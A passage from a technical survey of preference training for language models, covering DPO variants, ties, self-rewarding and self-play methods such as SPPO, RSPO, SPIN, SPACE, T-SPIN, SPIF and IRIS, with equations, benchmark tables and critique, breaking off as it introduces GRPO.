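Cho and colleagues observed the effect in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with scored answers. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, and the rejected ones did so faster, so the model must have shifted probability to other text. This was an extreme test because the model saw so little data so many times, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

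One common remedy adds a supervised loss on the preferred answer, with weight α. The total push on that answer is then proportional to βσ(−βh) + α. With typical settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part, and it provides almost all of the push once the pair saturates. In the experiment, this method drove the preferred answers towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from the reference. Another remedy, DPO-Positive, applies a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

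Cho and colleagues proposed bounded DPO, which replaces π(y_l) in the loss with the mixture

λπ(y_l) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l).

With λ = 0.5, this mixture can't fall below half of the rejected answer's original probability. Lowering that answer's probability can therefore add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the gap, and any further increase has to come from raising the preferred answer's probability. They proved that, for a single pair, the preferred answer keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

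They tested the methods on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

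Bounded DPO came first in each column, but the margins are small and each figure comes from a single run. Ordinary DPO also raised the smaller model's IFEval score, from 23.0 after supervised training to 25.3. DPO can still improve a model when the probabilities of the preferred answers fall, though the fall may reduce the gain.

### How much the difference within a pair matters

Pairs of similar answers cause the opposite problem, because the data contain too little difference to learn from. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which policy minimises the DPO loss when the dataset draws its preferred answers from a distribution π_w and its rejected answers independently from π_l. The solution is proportional to

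π_ref(y) · (π_w(y)/π_l(y))^(1/β).

If the preferred and rejected answers have the same distribution, the best policy under DPO is the reference policy, so the model learns nothing from the pairs. If the distributions differ slightly, a small β magnifies the difference. For example, suppose an answer makes up 12% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies its weight by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. In a small dataset, the gap between 10% and 12% could easily be due to chance.

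Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. On UltraFeedback prompts, keeping the worst answer as the rejected one and improving the preferred answer in steps raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied less, between 33.6% and 36.5%, when they kept the best answer as the preferred one and changed the rejected answer.

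They also changed the gap in reward score while keeping the preferred answers the same. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised it by 0.8. When the gaps were similar, better preferred answers raised it by 7 to 9 points. A wide gap therefore seems to matter much less than good preferred answers, at least once there is a clear difference. None of these datasets had an average gap close to zero, where the formula predicts that learning stops.

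A further test paired fixed, high-quality preferred answers with rejected answers from the current policy. (SPIN, a self-play method, uses similar pairs.) The average of ∇log π(y) over a policy's own answers is zero. When β is small, the weight is roughly constant, so the rejected answers' contributions nearly cancel and the gradient is close to that of supervised training on the preferred answers. The win rates supported this. DPO reached 37.6% and supervised training 35.8% on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset. The policy can therefore keep learning from good examples after the comparison has stopped adding much.

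### Recording a tie

Developers often discard pairs without a clear winner, as the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2 did. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, studied the effects of keeping them. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair.

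Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation treated as the winner, made the translations worse but kept the policy closer to the reference. The formula for the best gap explains why the policy stayed closer, since at p = 0.5 it should leave the relative odds of the two answers unchanged from the reference. In theory, a flexible enough model could still learn an arbitrary winner for every tied pair if each had only one label, but in the translation experiment the margins on tied pairs hardly grew during a single pass through the data.

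Chen, Yang and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, an answer wins with probability σ(m − α), where m is its margin over the other answer, and the probability left over after counting both answers' chances of winning is the probability of a tie. They set α to log 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. Training on a pair with a clear winner still increases the winner's margin, while training on a tied pair moves the margin towards zero, whichever answer was ahead.

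These versions matched the performance of DPO trained only on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference model. They were also much better at recognising new ties. DPO trained only on clear pairs gave most new tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. With β = 0.1, its margins on these pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 0.0 and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. Discarding ties avoids misleading labels, but it also removes examples that could teach a model to recognise ties.

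The Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 72% of tied pairs, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% rather than 87%.

### Models that judge their own answers

Developers can filter ties out of a fixed dataset, but in a *self-rewarding* model the training process may create them. Such a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The improved model writes and scores the next round.

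Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that as the policy improved, its worst answers improved too, and the preferred and rejected answers became more alike. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average quality gap within a pair, as scored by a separate judge, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size over four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

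They proved that the size of the bracket in the DPO gradient is at most

C · ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where h_w and h_l are the internal representations of the two answers and C is finite. If the representations become identical, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the gradient vanishes, even though the weight σ(−βh) may still be close to 0.5. The theorem assumes that each answer's representation fully determines its gradient, which is a simplification, and C can differ between pairs. A modest rise in similarity therefore doesn't say how much signal has gone.

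Their remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training:

1. The initial model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model, often an early one, becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
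4. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

Each round of this method involves two training runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 29.4% with the new method and 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.4 with the new method and 21.5 with ordinary self-rewarding. The new method also improved results in mathematics, factual questions and programming, which the training data did not specifically target.

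These comparisons change both answers in each pair at once. The experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that improving the preferred answers with the future model accounts for more of the gain than using worse rejected answers from the past one. Keeping the initial model as a permanent source of rejected answers could also cause saturation in a longer run, because almost any answer from a much stronger policy would beat those answers.

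### Confident verdicts on answers that mean the same

When two answers converge, the training signal disappears only if the judge scores them as about equal. If the judge still scores one as the clear winner, the signal remains and the policy learns from the judge's errors. *Self-play preference optimisation* (SPPO) is the clearest example.

SPPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced, treats training as a game between the policy and its own previous version, π_t. The policy writes five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates each answer's win rate P against the others, and training uses the best and the worst. The loss for each answer is

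[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (1/β)(P − ½)]².

Like IPO, SPPO has finite targets, but it relies on accurate win rates. An answer that wins half the time has a target of zero and should keep its probability. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used β = 0.001, which gives an answer with an estimated win rate of 0.9 a target of 400. If its true win rate is 0.5, the target should be zero.

They measured the similarity of the best and worst answers with a small language model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector. Even when the similarity was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, PairRM often gave one answer an extreme win rate. The pattern was the same with two other similarity models. Some of these extreme win rates may have been correct, because one wrong sign can ruin a mathematical answer without changing its vector much.

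The harm was also smaller than the paper's phrase "severe performance collapse" suggests. Over three rounds of SPPO, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose throughout, and Mistral-7B improved from the first round to the third on all three benchmarks.

S-SPPO makes two corrections. It first moves each win rate towards one half according to the similarity S of the two answers:

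P_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½).

With a similarity S of 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and the target drops from 400 to 20. With S = 0.3, the win rate becomes 0.78 and the target is still 280. The formula never reverses a verdict, so an error in the similarity measure can only weaken a useful signal. The formula deliberately flattens the objective where the judge is least trustworthy.

S-SPPO also adds a penalty when the policy's internal representations of the two answers are similar. The penalty is meant to stop these representations from merging, since the first correction leaves little signal to separate similar answers. Unlike the first correction, it contains no information about which verdicts to trust.

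Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested each correction on Llama-3-8B, using the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| With corrected win rates | 38.4 | 43.9 | 46.2 |
| With the representation penalty | 37.0 | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| With both (S-SPPO) | 38.2 | 44.8 | 47.5 |

By the third round, correcting the win rates had added 1.4 points, the representation penalty 0.4, and the two together 2.7. The penalty worked best with a weight between about 0.1 and 1. A much larger weight reduced performance, because two answers to the same question are naturally similar and forcing their representations too far apart interferes with learning. The full method also reversed the small declines, and Llama-3-8B rose from 30.0 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard and from 8.03 to 8.22 on MT-Bench.

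### Adding a reference policy to SPPO

SPPO measures change from the previous round's policy, so nothing in its loss limits the total distance from the original model. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds. The length-controlled win rate rose from 26.4% to 29.2% in round 3, then fell to 24.5% by round 9, while the average answer became almost twice as long. This looks like over-optimisation of PairRM's scores.

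RSPO adds a penalty for divergence from the original model, μ, to the SPPO loss. In practice, it estimates the usual KL penalty from the squared difference between log π(y) and log μ(y). For a single answer with an SPPO target of T and a penalty of weight λ, the combined loss is then lowest at

log π(y) = [log π_t(y) + T + λ log μ(y)]/(1 + λ).

If the judge rates the answers as equal, T is zero. With λ = 0.5, the best log-probability is then one third of the way from the previous policy's value back to the original model's. At the same λ, the penalty reduces the effect of T by a third, whether the judge's verdict is right or wrong.

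Tang and colleagues compared several penalties on Mistral-7B. The *forward* KL divergence, KL(μ ‖ π), averages over the original model's answers instead of the policy's, and the chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in probability more heavily. They measured variety with self-BLEU, which is lower when a model's answers to the same prompt overlap less.

| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 | Self-BLEU |
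|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0 | 0.739 |
| KL | 34.2 | 0.691 |
| KL and forward KL | 35.4 | 0.714 |

Stopping SPPO at its best round gave only 29.2%. The penalty therefore did more than end training early, unlike the one Gao and colleagues tested. More varied answers may be part of the reason, because the next round of comparisons needs answers that differ. But Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each model, partly on AlpacaEval itself, which probably inflates the result.

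RSPO and S-SPPO used the same preference model and source of prompts, and both papers quote the same SPPO baselines. Their length-controlled win rates after three rounds are therefore roughly comparable:

| Model | SPPO | S-SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 41.0 | 43.7 |

The general penalty improved results more than the correction aimed at similar answers did. One explanation is that PairRM also makes errors on answers that differ clearly, and S-SPPO does little to correct those errors.

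A reference policy helps only if it pulls against the preference model's errors. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical game in which the true solution lies between the starting point and the solution favoured by a faulty preference model. A well-chosen penalty stops the policy near the true solution, while unregularised training goes past it. If the true solution lay beyond the faulty model's solution, the same penalty would keep the policy further from the true one.

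## 2024 to 2026: Self-play fine-tuning against human-written answers

Preference training normally needs someone to judge which of two answers is better. Developers can skip this step if they assume that an answer from a good dataset is better than one the model wrote itself. In *self-play fine-tuning*, the model answers every prompt in such a dataset, trains to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, and then writes new answers for the next round. If training succeeds, the model's answers approach the dataset's in quality, and the assumption becomes less reliable.

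The best-known version is SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Let π_t be the policy at the end of the previous round, y the dataset's answer and y′ an answer from π_t. For any answer, define the scaled log-ratio

Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_t(y)).

SPIN minimises the average of

ℓ(Δ(y) − Δ(y′)), with ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

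This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the preferred one and the previous policy's answer as the rejected one. The previous policy is also the reference policy. The setup resembles a GAN in which the old version of the model is the generator and the new version is the discriminator.

One example prompt was a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer suggested buses, with a disclaimer about having no current data. The model's first answer gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, its answer included a similar disclaimer and described the options in general terms.

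Chen and colleagues proved that if π_t already matches the distribution of the dataset's answers, p, then no other policy has a lower loss, so training stops there. If π_t does not match p, some value of β gives another policy a lower loss. They also derived the best policy in each round. It is the DPO solution from the previous section, with p supplying the preferred answers and π_t the rejected ones, so it is proportional to

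π_t(y) · (p(y)/π_t(y))^(1/β).

A single round would move the policy all the way to p with β = 1, and a fifth of the way, measured in log-probabilities, with β = 5.

Ordinary supervised training has the same target as self-play, because its loss is also lowest when the policy matches the dataset. If self-play works better, the reason must be that it makes better use of a limited number of examples.

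### Gains that shrink each round

Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised training on the UltraChat200k dataset. They ran SPIN on 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and averaged the model's scores on six benchmarks.

| Stage | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | – |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 |
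| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 |

Another pass of supervised training on the dataset lowered the average to 57.23, so the comparison with the model's own answers did help. Training longer on the first set of answers gave a worse result than a second round with new answers.

The gains may have shrunk because the model was approaching the dataset's distribution, but either of two changes in the training settings could also explain it. The learning rate fell to a fifth from round 3 onwards, and β rose from 0.1 to 5 in round 4. DPO on new preference data then raised the average by a further 0.89, so the model could still learn from other information.

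Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed set of human answers limits what SPIN can achieve. In this experiment the limit was lower than it would have been with human-written answers, because UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's chat models.

### Whether the loss becomes flat at parity

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which share several authors, argue that SPIN's loss becomes constant once the model's answer is the same as the dataset's, making every policy optimal. Both papers blame this for SPIN's unstable results in later rounds. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism.

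The following calculation, which does not come from these papers, tests the criticism in three cases.

If y and y′ are identical, Δ(y) − Δ(y′) is zero and the loss is log 2 for every policy, so the criticism is correct for such a pair. But a policy can match the dataset's distribution without reproducing its answers word for word. If a prompt has 1,000 equally likely answers, two independent draws have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being identical.

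If the distributions match but the two answers may differ, each pair of answers is equally likely to occur in either order. With a linear loss, ℓ(m) = −m, the losses from the two orders cancel, so the average loss is zero for every policy. The criticism is correct here too, though Chen and colleagues had already rejected the linear loss because it has no lower limit.

The logistic loss that SPIN uses behaves differently because it is convex. The sum ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is greater than 2 log 2 unless m = 0, so any policy that treats two possible answers differently from π_t has a higher average loss. For small m, ℓ(m) is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. At matched distributions the average of m is zero and the average of m² is 2Var(Δ), so the expected loss near the current policy is about

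log 2 + Var(Δ)/4.

The loss is lowest when the model does not change, and it rises as the model moves away from that point. The proof that SPIN stops once the model matches the dataset's distribution relies on the same symmetry.

"SPACE" reaches the opposite conclusion partly because it misstates SPIN's loss as ℓ(Δ(y)) − ℓ(Δ(y′)), which averages to zero for every policy once the distributions match. "Triplets Better Than Pairs" gives the correct loss but argues only from the case where the two answers in a pair are identical.

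In this example, a prompt has two possible answers, and each makes up half of the dataset's answers and half of the previous policy's. The table shows the average loss for a new policy that gives the first answer with probability p.

| p | Identical pairs only | Linear loss | Logistic loss, β = 1 | Logistic loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.73 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.753 | 0.694 |
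| 0.88 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.910 | 0.696 |
| 0.98 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.356 | 0.703 |

When the model's answers match the human-written ones in distribution, SPIN's loss acts like a KL penalty on changes to the policy. For small changes, Var(Δ)/4 is approximately β²/2 times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The penalty's weight is therefore only 0.005 at β = 0.1, the value in SPIN's first three rounds, and 12.5 at β = 5.

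### Noise and overshooting

The bowl shape holds for the average over all possible pairs, but training uses a limited sample. At the start of a round, each pair of different answers pushes the policy towards the dataset's answer and away from the model's own. If the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, these pushes are random and cancel only on average.

In the two-answer example, suppose the policy has drifted from p = 0.5 to p = 0.73 and each batch contains 64 pairs, as in the SPIN experiments. At β = 0.1, the random part of a batch's gradient is typically about 3.5 times as large as the average gradient, which pulls the policy back. At β = 1, the average gradient is about 2.5 times as large as the random part. Smaller gradients also don't necessarily produce smaller steps, because Chen and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent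 typical size.

Repeating the same pairs worsens the problem. SPIN trained on each set of answers twice, with one human-written and one model-generated answer per prompt. A large model can lower its loss by memorising which answers came from the dataset, much as a GAN's discriminator can memorise its training images. On a finite sample, the loss may therefore keep falling for reasons unrelated to answer quality.

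A small β can also cause overshooting. Suppose the dataset gives one of two answers 50% of the time and the policy gives it 45% of the time. By the formula for the best policy, one round would raise this to 46% at β = 5 and to 50% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so one round would raise it to 86% and a second would take it almost to zero. The effect should be milder in real training, which stops long before it reaches the optimum. Still, either noise or overshooting could explain unstable results even if the loss is not flat.

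### T-SPIN and the initial model's answers

The method in "Triplets Better Than Pairs", T-SPIN, adds a third answer, y₀, from the model as it was before self-play. Its loss for each prompt is

ℓ(α log π(y) − α log π(y′)) + w·ℓ(α log π(y′) − α log π(y₀)).

The first term compares the dataset's answer with the latest model's, and the second compares the latest model's answer with the initial model's. The default settings are α = 1 and w = 0.1, except that w is zero in the first round, when the latest and initial models are the same.

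T-SPIN also drops the reference policy. SPIN trains on changes in log-probability relative to that policy, but the model generates answers according to the probabilities themselves. Wang and colleagues found that in SPIN's second round, nearly half of the samples had a higher training score but a lower probability of being generated.

When y and y′ are identical, the first term is constant, but the second still has a gradient that makes the latest answer more likely and the initial one less likely. This gradient reflects only how the model has changed since the start, so it points away from the initial model whether or not that brings the policy closer to the dataset.

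Removing the reference policy creates another problem. Wang and colleagues derived T-SPIN's loss by replacing SPIN's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. By the same calculation as before, the first term at matched distributions is about log 2 + α²Var(log π(y))/4 when the differences in log-probability are small. This term is lowest when every answer is equally likely, which is also the policy an entropy bonus favours when all rewards are equal. Training with T-SPIN therefore does not, in general, stay at the dataset's distribution after reaching it.

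The experiment used Zephyr-7B, 50,000 examples and five rounds, and averaged scores over ten benchmarks. The model scored 38.56 before self-play, and supervised training on all 200,000 examples gave 42.01.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without y₀ | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
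| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN's average fell by only 0.52 points from its peak because a gain on one benchmark partly offset a decline in the average of the other nine. Between rounds 3 and 5, its score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 14.5 to 22.9, while the average of the other nine fell from 44.1 to 42.6, almost back to its starting value of 42.5.

T-SPIN without the initial model's answers still has the term that supposedly becomes constant, yet its average rose slowly to 41.79 and levelled off rather than collapsing. Unlike SPIN, this variant has no reference policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding y₀ to SPIN. Wang and colleagues also tested the full triplet loss with a reference policy, and it did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

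Most of T-SPIN's advantage over the variant appeared in round 2, when its average jumped by 2.81 points, about 70% of which came from IFEval. The model was probably still far from parity this early in training, so the extra comparison must have helped in some way other than replacing a lost signal. It also gave the model 50,000 more answers to learn from.

### Past policies as opponents

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that SPIN's official code draws half of the rejected answers from the latest policy and half from the one before, although the published algorithm uses only the latest. Unlike the official code, the SPIN baseline in the T-SPIN comparison used only new answers from the latest policy in each round.

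Alami and colleagues tested this feature with Gemma-2B. After three rounds, the average score over six benchmarks was 47.60 with a mixture of two past policies and 46.69 with only the latest. The model trained with the mixture improved each round, while the other hardly changed. They also tried *fictitious play*, in which the rejected answers come equally from all previous policies. This slightly improved writing, humanities and science but made reasoning slightly worse.

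A mixture of past policies resembles the archives of old opponents used in coevolution. When the current policy matches the dataset, the older policies' answers still differ from the dataset's, so the comparison retains a signal. But the policy may then overshoot the dataset's frequencies. Suppose the dataset and the current policy both give a certain answer 80% of the time, and an older policy gave it 60% of the time. With β = 1 and an equal mixture of the two policies, the loss is lowest when the new policy gives that answer 87% of the time.

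Both versions in the Gemma test also had a KL penalty towards the base model. Alami and colleagues showed that adding this penalty is equivalent to replacing SPIN's reference policy with one proportional to

π_t(y)^a · π_base(y)^(1−a).

The experiments used a = 0.95, because the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much when a was below 0.8. At parity, if the rejected answers come from the latest policy, this loss is lowest at the combined reference policy. It therefore pulls the model slightly back towards the base model and away from the dataset. In charts of MT-Bench results, the penalty seemed to help most in humanities and science subjects.

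### SPACE and noise contrastive estimation

SPACE scores the dataset's answer and the model's answer separately. It uses *noise contrastive estimation*, which learns an unknown probability distribution by training a classifier to separate real data from noise with a known distribution. Like a GAN's optimal discriminator, the best classifier determines the ratio of the data density to the noise density. Multiplying the noise density by that ratio gives the data density.

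Here the noise is the previous policy, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Define r(y) as log(π(y)/π_t(y)), which is Δ(y) with β = 1. With one generated answer for each dataset answer, the loss is

ℓ(r(y)) + ℓ(−r(y′)).

The classifier's estimated probability that an answer is real is π(y)/(π(y) + π_t(y)), where π is the new policy and π_t is the previous one, so the classifier and the new policy are the same model. Wang and colleagues proved that the average loss is lowest when π matches the dataset's distribution, whatever the previous policy was.

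When the two answers in a pair are identical, SPACE's loss is ℓ(r) + ℓ(−r), which is lowest at r = 0, or no change. This is the one case where SPIN's logistic loss is constant. When the distributions match but the answers differ, SPACE's average loss near r = 0 is about 2 log 2 plus a quarter of the average of r². SPIN's average loss also has a minimum there, but at β = 0.1 its curvature is about 100 times smaller.

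At the start of a round, when every log-ratio is zero, SPIN and SPACE push the policy in the same direction, but they differ once the policy starts to move. SPACE's push on the dataset's answer is weighted by σ(−r), which is close to zero by r = 5. SPIN at β = 0.1 reaches the same sigmoid value only when the log-ratio gap is 50. SPACE therefore stops pushing on each pair much earlier. A SPIN run with β = 1 would be a useful control.

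Scoring the answers separately also addresses a problem with DPO, in which both answers can become less likely. During SPIN's first round, Wang and colleagues saw the scores of both answers fall while the gap between them widened. Under SPACE, the dataset's answers became more likely and the model's own became less likely.

They tested both methods on Mistral-7B over five rounds, with ten benchmarks and a starting average of 48.42.

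| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SPACE clearly leads SPIN, but parity between the model's answers and the dataset's is unlikely to be the reason. This Mistral-7B was a base model, without Zephyr's supervised training on UltraChat, so its first answers should have been easy to tell from the dataset's. Even in round 1, SPIN gained almost nothing. Much of the later change in its results came from the mathematics problems in GSM8K, where it scored 38.3, 32.9, 40.3 and then 34.9.

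Generating more answers helped SPACE at first. With three generated answers for each dataset answer, the average after one round was 51.25 instead of 50.18. By the third round, both versions had reached 51.83.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general theory in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. *Adversarial imitation learning* trains a reward function to score an expert's behaviour above a learner's, and trains the learner's policy to earn a high reward. SPIN fits this description, with the dataset as the expert and Δ as the reward, so a single model provides both the reward and the policy.

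In this theory, the loss and the regulariser for the reward determine which distance between the policy and the dataset the training reduces. SPIN reduces the *total variation distance* (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) with a linear loss, and the KL divergence with a logistic loss. Li and colleagues proved that each round of logistic SPIN multiplies KL(p ‖ π_t) by at most 1 − 1/β, so at β = 5 the divergence falls by at least 20% per round. The proof requires each round to reach its optimum and β to be at least 1, so it does not cover the usual setting of β = 0.1.

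Their own method, SPIF, adds a regulariser based on the chi-squared divergence, which charges the reward for its average squared size. With a charge of strength c, the best reward for an answer is

(1/c) · (p(y) − π(y))/(p(y) + π(y)).

This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. An answer three times as common in the dataset as in the policy's output gets a reward of 1/(2c), and when all answers are equally common in both, every reward is zero.

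In practice, SPIF trains Δ towards 1/c for the dataset's answers and towards −1/c for the model's own. When the distributions match, the two targets cancel and the average loss is 1/c² plus the average of Δ². This loss is again lowest at Δ = 0, where the model does not change.

The targets alone can't have restrained training much, though. The experiments used c = 2 and β = 0.001, so a log-probability would have to change by 500 to reach a target of 0.5. A second penalty, on the squared change in log-probability, reduces that change to roughly 1. Removing this penalty lowered one benchmark score by 1.9 points and three others by less than 0.4. Training had presumably stopped far short of the targets, where a squared loss behaves much like the linear one.

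SPIN's gradient was about 10⁴ in size at first and soon fell to about 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that SPIN is unstable. The fall looks more like saturation than parity, because at parity individual pairs of different answers still contribute to the gradient with a weight of about 0.5. A gradient that vanishes during training suggests that the model has learned to separate almost all its training pairs.

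They ran three models for three rounds with five random seeds, using SPIN's official code and recommended settings. Averaging their four main benchmarks gives these results:

| Model | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | SPIN, round 3 | SPACE, round 3 | SPIF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
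| Qwen3-14B | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |

SPIN did not collapse in any of these runs. It was trained on answers from the two most recent rounds, so part of the instability in the T-SPIN comparison may come from leaving out the older answers. However, three rounds may be too few to see a late decline. In a six-round run, SPIF stopped improving after round 3.

### Changing the divergence during training

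IRIS lets the measure of distance change during training. It is based on the Rényi divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence and has an adjustable order, written here as k. With r defined as for SPACE, the loss is

−(1/(k − 1)) · log(average of e^((k−1)r) over dataset answers) + (1/k) · log(average of e^(kr) over generated answers).

When k is above 1, this gives most weight to the answers with the highest scores, including the model's own answers that it wrongly rates highly. As k approaches 1, the dataset's answers receive equal weight. IRIS sets k to 1 plus half the measured gap between the average scores of the two groups, within limits of 0.5 and 3. Taken literally, the published formula makes this gap zero at the start of a round, when π and π_t are the same model, so it doesn't fully specify the schedule.

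When the distributions of model and human-written answers match, the loss near the current policy is about Var(r)/2 for any order k. Adjusting k therefore makes almost no difference at that point, and any benefit has to come from earlier in training. On Zephyr-7B, the average score was 43.14 with the best fixed k, 43.92 with a schedule that reduced k at a preset rate, and 44.57 with the adaptive version.

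Liao and colleagues also ran the four earlier methods on the same model, with the same 50,000 examples and ten benchmarks:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.08 | 39.77 | 41.17 | 40.77 | about 40.3 |
| SPACE | 41.10 | 41.48 | 41.88 | 42.21 | 42.40 |
| T-SPIN | 39.90 | 42.51 | 42.90 | 43.36 | 43.56 |
| SPIF | 40.64 | 41.69 | 42.40 | 42.18 | 41.91 |
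| IRIS | 40.90 | 43.12 | 43.77 | 44.28 | 44.57 |

Supervised training on all 200,000 examples scored 41.99. SPIN never reached that score, and SPACE and SPIF only just passed it. SPACE's best average was 1.2 points above SPIN's here, compared with 3.1 on Mistral-7B.

The results do not follow the shape of the loss at parity. SPIF's loss has a minimum at "no change", but its results declined after round 3, whereas T-SPIN's loss has no such minimum and its results improved in every round. A method's behaviour away from parity, such as how strongly it trains on pairs it has already separated, probably matters more.

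These differences are also small compared with the changes in individual benchmark scores between rounds, and the experiments cover at most six rounds and models of up to 14 billion parameters. A more direct test would freeze the model after each round and train a new classifier to tell its answers from the dataset's, as Arjovsky and Bottou did with images. If the classifier could still do this easily when the benchmark scores began to fall, parity could not be the cause of the fall.

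## 2025 to 2026: Groups of answers that all receive the same reward

Self-play fine-tuning compares a model's answers with answers from a dataset, whereas *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) compares them only with each other. A program scores each answer, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. A correct answer usually receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

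The best-known algorithm for this is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same reward. This happens on questions that are far too hard and, increasingly, on questions the model has learned to solve.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

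For each question, the policy writes a group of G answers, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

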